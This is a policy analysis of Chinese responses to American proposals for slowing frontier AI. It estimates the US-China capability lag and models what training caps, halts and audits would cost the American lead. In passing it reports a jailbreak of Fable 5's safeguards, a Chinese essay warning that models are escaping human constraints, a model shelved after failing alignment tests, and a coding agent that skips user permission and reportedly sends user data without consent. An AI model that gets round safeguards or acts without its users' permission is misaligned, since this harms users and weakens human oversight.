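The argument that Anthropic proposed the pause for commercial reasons rests mainly on timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, about a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It proposed the pause on 4 June and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Yao and colleagues add that the figures Anthropic used to show how close the danger was, such as the share of its code that Claude now writes, would also impress investors. They also note that Amodei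 never signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, when his company was worth far less.

The timing of the listing is suggestive at best, because a company that has warned about AI since its founding will sometimes issue a warning in the same week as a financial filing. The June releases are harder to excuse, although Anthropic had said it would slow down only if others did. The Fudan researchers saw Anthropic act as its conditional offer allowed, and they took this as a reason not to believe the offer.

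Their technical argument is that nobody could check or enforce a pause. Anthropic had admitted that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the researchers add that there is no agreed standard for checking them and no independent body to do it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks, which would hide more of the leading work from outsiders. Developers also update their models every few months or weeks, so the models might change several times during negotiations. Thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all. This matters less for a cap on the largest training runs, which very few organizations can afford.

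The national-security argument probably matters most to a Chinese reader. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop these rules when the Pentagon asked. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. To many Americans, the company appeared to have sacrificed business for its principles. The Fudan researchers point out that the rules mainly protect Americans and don't restrict foreign intelligence work. They cite a Financial Times report of 5 June, the day after Anthropic proposed the pause, that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive hacking operations.

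Much of the material for these doubts comes from Anthropic's American rivals and critics. Yao and colleagues quote David Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper open models, Sam Altman on "fear-based marketing", and the scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun on why self-improving AI is further off than Anthropic thinks. To persuade Chinese analysts who distrust Anthropic, the US government would therefore have to answer some of the same complaints at home.

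They think company initiatives are unlikely to solve AI safety without enforcement by states, which suggests that they would take a law more seriously than a promise. They also think no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. A binding American limit would contradict that expectation, and unexpected acts can change observers' minds more than expected ones.

### The June directive as an export control

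The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic is the closest Chinese commentators have come to seeing Washington bind a frontier developer. The order restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside tests of large models, government power to block unsafe ones, and tighter chip controls by a coalition of democracies. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, also at Fudan's center, discussed the order three days later in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

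Yao and Guo treat the directive as an export control that hurt an American company. They write that Amodei had tried to repair relations with the Trump administration by adopting its view of competition with China, then learned that this did not exempt him. They worry about the damage to Anthropic's global business and never consider whether the order might have been an act of American restraint. In their later article on the pause proposal, Fudan University's researchers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read Anthropic's proposal and decided to act while they still could.

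Anthropic said the government issued the order because it was worried about a narrow "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a trick for getting around its safeguards. But the order sorted users by nationality, so from China it looked like the company's existing ban on Chinese-controlled customers, now with the force of law.

In a prominent account in late August, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天) wrote that nobody had stopped any of Anthropic's oversteps. It did not mention the order that the US government had used 11 weeks earlier to force the company to withdraw its two newest models. The writers may have left the order out because it contradicted their argument. It was also easy to omit because it restricted foreigners and lasted 18 days.

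Two articles and an omission are thin evidence, but they suggest that Chinese observers pay attention to whom a limit protects as well as how much it hurts the company. A cap on training would avoid the directive's main fault because it would restrict what the company could build for Americans as well as foreigners.

### Yuyuantantian's two conditions

*Anthropic得了美国病* appeared on 30 August on an account that, according to Bloomberg, often signals official policy thinking. Chinese officials were then preparing for talks with the United States and still asking what would be on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send. The article's conditions may therefore be an opening negotiating position as much as a settled view.

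In the post, Yuyuantantian attacks Anthropic's political ambitions, lobbying and planned stock market listing, as well as its programming tool, Claude Code. It repeats an accusation by China's industry ministry that the tool sent users' locations and identity data to remote servers without their consent. It also cites complaints from developers, one of whom found the tool contacting a website every few seconds. It objects to a mode, on by default since 14 August, in which the software decides which actions need no permission. It adds that Trump's June executive order was weaker than an earlier draft, giving the government early access to new models for 30 days instead of 90.

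From there the account moves to the talks, and sets out two principles.

1. The two countries must distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. They need a scientific definition that both accept, which no single country or company may announce alone. They can then jointly test and jointly limit capabilities that could cause serious harm, while leaving ordinary research and commercial use free of "secret interference".
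2. The United States must show that its rules are equally effective for its own companies, through investigations, disclosure and third-party audits, before it asks China to restrict the release of models and disclose risks.

American commentators have mostly discussed the second condition, but the more encouraging statement is in the first, where an account close to the government wrote that China and the United States could limit dangerous capabilities together. The statement required no commitment, and the account gave no example of a dangerous capability. It is still encouraging because the account could easily have dismissed all such limits as a trick and did not.

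The second condition is less demanding than a compute cap and addresses a different problem. It calls for investigations, disclosure and audits, which would not slow any American developer much. The misconduct that the account cites in support of this condition concerns data and permissions, which a limit on training would not affect. (An agent that skips the user's permission is arguably a small case of the control problem that worries Anthropic, but the account treats it as a violation of users' rights.) Congress could therefore impose a large sacrifice on American developers and still not do what the post asked. A law requiring audits of the data that AI programming tools send back to their developers would come closer.

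The account also grants that Anthropic sincerely believes it is right and that its own safety standards are the world's, but it calls this lack of self-doubt the greatest danger. Huang Jingyang had made a gentler version of the same argument to Huxiu.

### The ministries and Global Times in September

China's official statements of September answered different American actions, though news reports often group them together. On 9 September the commerce ministry replied to US accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a spokesperson saying that distillation was common practice, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the accusations showed "anxiety and double standards". The ministry threatened countermeasures if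 the United States used the accusations as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. The statement came three days before Amodei published his call for a slowdown and did not concern one.

Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covered the reply on 14 September, and *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes it at more length. In the remarks Chen quotes, Guo did not say whether slowing down was a bad idea.

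Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was less careful. In an editorial reported by The Straits Times, it accused Amodei of wanting to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. It also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. This warning suggests that the paper saw loss of control as a real risk, not just an American invention, and objected to the remedy.

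The best Chinese argument against Amodei's essay is that it contradicts itself. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made this argument in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Amodei wrote that his measures on chips and distillation would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, but he also admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation. A defender could answer that pressure might persuade China to cooperate, but Xiang describes the plan accurately. In the same report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gave a commercial explanation, saying that Anthropic is losing ground to cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that companies gain political importance and higher valuations when they make AI seem dangerous,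 but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

Two days later the paper turned to the American opponents of a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes analysts who say that the executives who want to slow down and the politicians who refuse both aim to contain China. If both positions prove the same motive, no American policy on the pace of AI could count as evidence against it. But one of those analysts, Ma Jihua, also made a testable prediction. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants its competitors to slow down while it keeps going.

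Global Times applied the same test to particular companies on 18 September. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that a company which truly believed in a slowdown would behave accordingly, and then listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power:

- $35 billion with Lambda
- $45 billion with Nscale
- about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX
- more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years

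The newspaper is describing a costly signal. Its standard would require evidence that a developer gave up training it could otherwise have done. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a first, small example. Six weeks of the SpaceX contract cost about $1.7 billion, but the company can use rented chips to serve customers while it waits to train, so it probably gave up much less than that.

Some critics in these articles thought America was regulating too much. Chen quotes another, Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan, who complained instead that Washington's fixation on containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Xin also warned that AI governance must not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. A domestic American limit would address his complaint, but whether it confirmed his warning would depend on how it was designed.

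### Chinese engineers who distrust Anthropic

The reaction to a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, suggests that this hostility does not exist only because editors ordered it. Liu explained why he kept working on AI and wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang reports that the post went viral, Chinese business outlets covered it sympathetically, and commenters on technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, with some calling Anthropic "techno-fascist".

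Online comments are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, and censors remove some views, but Liu had little to gain from repeating the government's line on Anthropic in a personal blog post about his own job. Zhang finds it worrying that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to see them as driven only by hostility to China. Until recently, she writes, Chinese technologists thought they and the Americans shared a belief in technology and a practical approach to business.

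Zhang also recounts telling a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks democracies should lead in a technology this powerful. The attendee was baffled that this was his whole reason. Zhang observes that political analysts in Beijing prefer to explain American behavior through balance sheets and opinion polls, so they miss how strongly some Americans believe what they say. If she is right, these analysts might take more notice of a limit that cost American companies money than of another essay about the companies' convictions.

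Liu, though, wants everyone to have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply. He fears that a few companies will keep the best systems for themselves. A license that stopped OpenAI from releasing a strong model but let it keep using the model internally would make that more likely. A cap on training would at least stop American companies from building the system he doesn't want them to own.

### Chinese voices closer to the American warnings

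Some prominent Chinese scientists have long agreed that AI could be catastrophic. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, signed the 2023 letter that Amodei did not. That July, he and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, where Zeng spoke of a risk of human extinction. Zeng holds no Anthropic shares, so what Chinese newspapers write about the motives of American companies does not apply to him.

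Xue Lan, a senior Chinese government adviser who heads the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian is vice dean, has gone further on policy by calling for binding limits. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which he co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, argues that governments must be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if they show worrying abilities. In March 2024 Xue also signed a list of red lines with Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which is close to the ban on automated AI research that some Americans now propose.

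TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI and makes preventing it one of its principles. However, it is only guidance and sets no limit on what Chinese companies may build. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

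Qiushi is also a state outlet, so its essay is no better a guide to private belief than the Global Times editorials. Together, though, they show that party publications can treat loss of control as real and still accuse Amodei of exploiting it, which means the official line does not simply dismiss AI danger as an American hoax. An American cap would have an audience in China that already understands the reason for it. But that audience does not need a cap to convince it that AI is dangerous, and agreeing about the danger has not led anyone in the Chinese government to endorse Amodei's plan.

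### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi held a summit in May. On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on "a just and equitable system" for governing AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The phrase reflects a common Chinese position that the fairness of the rules matters as well as their safety. By early September, according to Xinhua, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

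Yuyuantantian wrote in August that controls on frontier models were an important topic for the Americans in the preparations, and that people on the US side were discussing how to get China to agree to restrict models with dangerous capabilities. As the account described it, the United States was asking for limits on Chinese models and had not said what it would do about its own, which explains much of the post's tone.

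Nothing in Bessent's alert proposal in New York, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that followed in September, or the November understanding on military AI restricts what a developer in either country may build. Trump and Bessent had publicly ruled out an American slowdown before the White House announced the dialogue. The Chinese government has therefore never had to accept or refuse an American offer of matching limits, and its silence on the subject is very weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

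### Which Chinese objections a cap would answer

The proposals that Chinese critics attacked were mostly voluntary or conditional, so some of their objections, but not all, would lose force if Congress simply capped the size of American training runs. The table assumes a cap that is unilateral, set by law, and low enough to stop the leading developers from training larger models for a while.

| Objection | Who has made it | Would a binding compute cap answer it? |
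|---|---|---|
| American developers call for a slowdown but do not slow down | Global Times; Fudan University | Yes, if outsiders can see that they have obeyed |
| Companies' promises mean little without state enforcement | Fudan University | Yes |
| Warnings about AI are a way to attract investors | Fudan University; Liu Shaoshan | Mostly, because a cap would limit what the companies can sell |
| Safety rules protect large companies from small ones | Fudan University; Liu Dian of Fudan's China Institute | Yes for a cap on the largest runs, if it does not exempt existing models; audits and licenses could make the problem worse |
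| The United States does not apply its rules to its own companies | Yuyuantantian | Partly, but the account asked for audits of how products treat users |
| Nobody can verify a slowdown | Fudan University | No, unless the law also provides for inspection |
| American safety rules leave out military and intelligence work abroad | Fudan University | Only if the cap covers models built for the government |
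| Americans alone decide what counts as dangerous | Yuyuantantian | No |
| Safety is a pretext for holding China back | Global Times; Xiang Ligang | Not if chip controls tighten at the same time |
| China cannot use the best American models | Officials cited by Bloomberg | No |

A cap addresses the complaint that American companies are hypocrites better than it addresses complaints about how the United States treats China, which are the closest to official Chinese policy. The commerce ministry, for example, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. An American law that kept OpenAI at its current scale would not address that accusation if Chinese companies still struggled to buy chips, even if OpenAI strongly disliked the law.

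The Chinese response to a cap would therefore depend heavily on the measures that came with it. If Congress passed a cap in the same bill as new chip controls, Xiang Ligang could repeat his September criticism almost unchanged, since the United States would again be asking for restraint while trying to widen its lead. He would need a new argument if the bill left China out. Some of the analysts whom Qi quotes would no doubt find one, perhaps that the cap was meant to shame China into accepting limits too. But this would be harder to believe each month that Chinese developers gained on American ones.

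The US government could also answer some objections without a cap. It could order an outside audit of what American programming tools do with users' data, the step Yuyuantantian came closest to requesting. It could also invite Chinese scientists to help define dangerous capabilities before writing a definition into American law. They could build on a principle that Xue Lan and his Western colleagues agreed on in 2024, that AI should not improve itself without human approval.

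## What limits would cost the American lead

A limit on American developers would give Chinese developers time to catch up. The loss to the United States depends on how far behind they are, and published estimates for 2026 range from almost level to nine months behind.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI scores models on an index of overall capability, then counts the months until a Chinese model matches the best American one. Since 2023 that lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. An American model has led the index throughout.

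The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and gets similar results. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. At hacking, it matched a Claude model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), also found a shorter lag in hacking, with the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

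Two estimates from November seem to conflict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that China's lag might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, wrote that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. Five months is not much less than six, so the change is smaller than the committee suggests. Both estimates could be right, since China may be closer in hacking than in other abilities.

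Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concludes that the gap "has effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at about 3%.

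By early December, the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten.

### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford's percentage is easy to misread. The points appear to come from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, on a scale where zero has no particular meaning, so a percentage of the total has little meaning either. On such a scale, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

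1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That lead is small, but it only reflects which answers people prefer. Someone who wants help with an email may not notice which model is better at a week-long programming task.

Easy tests also hide differences between models. When CAISI tested both models on high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train their models on its questions.

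Artificial Analysis redesigned its index in October for similar reasons. It raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave more than half of the total weight to four complex agentic tasks. On a test of independent research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only four points on the old index in January, so part of China's apparent decline comes from the harder tests. But the gap on the new index also grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

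A gap in points is hard to convert into months. If American models always gained seven points every six weeks, an 18-point gap would represent less than four months of progress. But three American companies released new models in those six weeks, so the usual pace is probably slower and the gap longer. Estimates in months are also limited to the recent past, because analysts can work out a lag only once a Chinese model has matched an earlier American one.

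All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American developers also have stronger models that they keep for themselves, including the ones behind the hacking incidents of July 2026. If they hold back more than Chinese developers do, the real lead is longer than the published one.

The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in model performance, perhaps because a follower can learn from models that others paid to develop. Huxiu cites a calculation by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times what ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. The gap in spending is similar. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three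 years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead over China, but the lead may be only four or five months in hacking, the ability that worries Washington most.

### Paperwork and testing

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 what safety rules would cost. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous behavior, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company, which would pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be about a thousandth of the training cost. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1%. He added 1% for outside audits and location checks for chips.

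Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If rules made training 2% more expensive, the best American model could be about 9.8 times as large as the best Chinese one instead of ten times. His figures imply that the United States would lose less than a week:

log₁₀(10 / 9.8) × (365 to 730 days) ≈ 3 to 6 days

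The estimate relies on guesses and private conversations, but these would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if the rules added 20% to the cost of training, the American lead would shrink by one to two months. The state laws now in force or about to take effect are similar to the rules the estimate covers, so they seem unlikely to shorten the lead by much.

Alexander compares this with the effect of selling chips to China. He cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that one proposed sale of advanced Nvidia chips would have cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, the sale would have shortened the American lead by eight to 17 months. The Trump administration has since allowed sales of a different chip, the H200, which weakens any argument that losing a few days to an audit would be unacceptable.

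Alexander would worry more about rules for the people who use AI than about limits on frontier developers, which hardly affect those users. Colorado's 2024 law required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. Such rules could discourage small organizations from using AI at all, and he thinks China is most likely to win in everyday applications.

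### Delayed releases

Several American model releases were delayed in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much limits would shorten the American lead. A Commerce Department order kept Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days. After showing GPT-5.6 to a few partners, OpenAI waited 12 days for the government to approve a broad launch. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited at most seven weeks for a stronger model.

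None of these delays clearly helped China. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, the month of the Fable order. But Bloomberg Intelligence attributed the drop to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released four days after the order and must have trained before it. In the autumn, while OpenAI was without its planned model, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index widened.

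These delays mostly affected one company at a time. Anthropic and Google also released new models in November, so OpenAI may have lost customers to them, but the United States lost very little. A law that delayed every developer at once would set the country back more.

Delaying a model's release need not slow research. OpenAI could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra to write code and run experiments, if it thought that was safe. The Fable order was worse for research, because it kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from using the company's best models. Delays also reduce sales, which pay for chips, but a company that can raise $65 billion in one round can withstand a month of lower sales.

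A mandatory 30-day government test before release seems likely to do little to reduce the American lead if developers may use the model internally while they wait, because Chinese developers also have to wait longer to copy it. But allowing internal use makes the test less useful for safety.

### Capping or halting training

Limits on training cost more, because they slow American progress itself. A simple model shows how much of the lead would survive:

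remaining lead = *L* − *D*(1 − *s*)

*L* is the lead in months, and *D* is how many months of progress American developers lose because of the limit. Chinese developers would normally gain *D* months on them. But some share of Chinese progress, *s*, depends on copying the American frontier, and the model assumes that this share stops when the frontier does. With a seven-month lead and a six-month halt, one month remains if *s* is 0, and four months remain if *s* is 0.5. (Both values of *s* are illustrative.)

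For a halt, *D* is simply its length. For a ceiling on training runs it takes some arithmetic. Suppose Congress froze runs at today's largest size for a year. At the rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, better algorithms would still halve the computation a model needs every eight months, so a year of them would be worth about 2.8 times as much computation. If developers would otherwise have used four times as much as well, which is an assumption, better algorithms would supply about 43% of a normal year's progress:

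ln 2.8 / (ln 2.8 + ln 4) ≈ 0.43

The ceiling would therefore cost the other 57%, or about seven months.

Amodei's "speed limit" on using each new model to build the next would shorten the American lead by much less. If the new model let researchers work 20% faster than the old one, the work they did during a 90-day wait would have taken 75 days with the new model, so they would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 45 days.

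The table takes a seven-month lead and applies each limit to every American developer.

| Limit | American progress lost, in months (*D*) | Lead left if *s* = 0 | Lead left if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, testing and audits | 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 90-day speed limit, for one new model | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Six-week delay in training | 1.4 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Six-month halt in training | 6 | 1 | 4 |
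| One-year ceiling at today's largest run | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| One-year halt in training | 12 | −5 | 1 |

The first three limits leave most of the lead intact. A long ceiling or halt could erase it. If the lead is four months, a six-month halt with no copying would leave the United States two months behind.

The model probably understates how much of the lead a long halt would lose, because China could still copy the American models already on sale. A Chinese developer seven months behind could keep learning from them until it had almost caught up, and only then would the lack of newer models to copy slow it down. In a one-year halt with *s* at 0.5, China would close the seven-month gap in seven months, advance at half speed for the other five, and finish two and a half months ahead, rather than one month behind as the model estimates. Washington could prevent this by making companies withdraw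 their best models too, but they would then lose most of their business.

A halt also delays abilities that Americans would otherwise have had, whatever China does. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Six months of progress is therefore worth a factor of

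2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Public models can now manage tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At the current rate of growth in task length, a six-month halt would mean going without models that can manage tasks of about 86 hours. People who fear such models want that, but a company that hoped to use them for drug research would count it as a loss.

A six-month delay may shrink the American lead by more than six months if AI is speeding up its own development. Company figures reported by Huxiu suggest that it is. At Anthropic, the share of model development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the daily work done by AI agents per researcher rose from the equivalent of half a working day in May to 5.7 working days in October. But the number of experiments per OpenAI employee who runs them was only 1.68 times its 2025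 level, so research output has evidently grown much more slowly than the agents' hours.

### How much China depends on American models

American officials think that *s* is large. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and wrote that large Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' outputs. The committee gave no figure and wanted penalties for the practice, but some Chinese commentary agrees with it. Huxiu's article says that Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia chips and distillation for two years, and complains that the United States is blocking both.

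Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the best American models on 41 software flaws. The American models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this weakness as support for White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The reasoning is presumably that American companies block dangerous hacking requests from the public, which would leave a copier with few examples to learn from. But Moonshot might also have spent less effort on the model's hacking ability.

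Zhipu's progress suggests the opposite. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so Zhipu could hardly have distilled it on a large scale, yet Zhipu matched the model's hacking ability in about five months. Zhipu may have learned something from Fable 5, a later model that Anthropic sold to the public, but Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking requests.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lists Chinese dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, but he offers little evidence against it. In his footnote on distillation, he mainly argues that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI, and that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a piracy claim is a poor judge of copying. *America First*, whose case for a slowdown needs *s* to be high, makes the better objection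 that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American developers now use.

Chinese developers also learn from published research. A training cap would not stop American scientists from publishing, although they might have fewer large experiments to write about. Alexander thinks most advances in either country soon reach the other through publication or theft. If so, *s* includes much more than distillation, and some of the copying would continue despite a halt.

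The steady lag since 2023 does not establish the value of *s*, because a developer that copied everything and an independent one with fewer chips could both end up seven months behind. The best test would be a long period in which American companies released nothing, and there has not been one. If the American crackdown on distillation succeeds, it will lengthen the lead but reduce *s*, so Chinese developers will depend less on American progress by the time a halt begins. A government planning a long limit should assume that *s* is low, since it would lose far more by overestimating *s* than by underestimating it.

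### Costs and savings outside the model

A cap on American developers would not bind companies elsewhere, so some researchers and investors might move to countries where they could train larger models. If the law covered only data centers in the United States, American companies could train abroad, and if it covered only American companies, founders could register new ones in another country. US export controls on the chips they would need close off part of this route. Brookings puts the spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and these companies cannot easily move a data center once they have built it. Researchers can leave more easily, and although few would emigrate to avoid a six-month halt, a ceiling with no end date would give them a much stronger reason to go.

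American customers might also switch to Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that many American companies already use them, and investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool came to adopt them. For now, the best American models are hard to beat even on price. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and costs an average of $1.01 a task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08. A few months of delay would not reverse this advantage, but a year's halt might.

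The value of a month's lead is disputed. ChinAI's Ding studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, a country that starts six months late loses little. Ding also argues that China is slow to adopt new technology, and notes that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He grants that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development, but doubts this will happen. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its output.

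Alexander believes AI may soon matter more than anything else, but he thinks China's leaders do not share that belief. He says they accept models one or two years behind the American ones and hope to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing toward other goals. If so, an American pause would give China something its leaders value less than Americans suppose. They might value it more now that AI has begun, over the past year, to do a noticeable share of AI research.

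Some limits could lengthen the lead. Alexander expects security rules like those in California's law to also keep out Chinese spies. Location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. He cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, but only ten times as much with smuggling.

Limits could also save time by preventing accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the incidents of July 2026, and a worse accident could lead to a much longer stop. If there is a 10% chance of an accident that would make Congress shut down training for a year, and testing and audits cut that chance to 5%, they would save an expected 0.6 months (5% of 12 months). That is three times the delay the table gives for such rules. A six-month halt would lose more time than it saved, because even removing the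 danger completely would save only an expected 1.2 months. Supporters of a halt have to rely instead on the harm that an accident would do to people, which could be far greater than the loss of a few months' lead over China.

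## Whether a limit would reveal sincerity and last

A six-month halt in training would use up most of a seven-month US lead. Whether Beijing would learn anything about US sincerity from the halt depends on how much it would hurt a US government that was only pretending to want restraint.

### Which limits an insincere government would copy

Imagine two possible American governments. One fears advanced AI and has no wish to dominate China. The other does want to dominate China and would use a safety limit as cover. Either would benefit if Beijing believed it was sincere, since China might then accept a matching limit or stop treating every American proposal as a trap. Beijing can tell the two apart by a limit if

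cost to the sincere government < benefit of being believed < cost to the dominance-seeker

Suppose the benefit is 5 for either government, and the loss from the limit is 3 for the sincere government and 8 for the dominance-seeker. (The units are arbitrary, as in the assurance game.) The sincere government loses less because it cares about the accidents that the limit prevents, and the dominance-seeker loses more because it gives up the lead it wants. Adopting the limit would therefore leave the sincere government with a net gain of 2 and the dominance-seeker with a net loss of 3. Only the sincere government adopts it, so Beijing learns which one it is dealing with.

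A limit could also freeze today's ranking, for example if Congress capped American training runs and tightened chip controls enough to hold Chinese developers where they are. A US government seeking dominance would keep most of what it wants, so its loss from the limit would drop to 2 and it would gain 3 by adopting it. Both types of US government would then adopt the limit, and Beijing would learn nothing from it, even if American developers complained loudly.

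A limit can also be too severe to work as a signal. If the sincere government would lose 6 by adopting it, neither government would adopt it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is a common obstacle. A state that means its threats can often show determination without losing anything, but even an honest state usually has to give up some security to look harmless. In Yoder's account, arms control is convincing only if it favors the other side, because a hostile state would also sign an agreement that favored itself. By that standard, an American limit would have to let China gain ground, which even a sincere president might refuse to allow.

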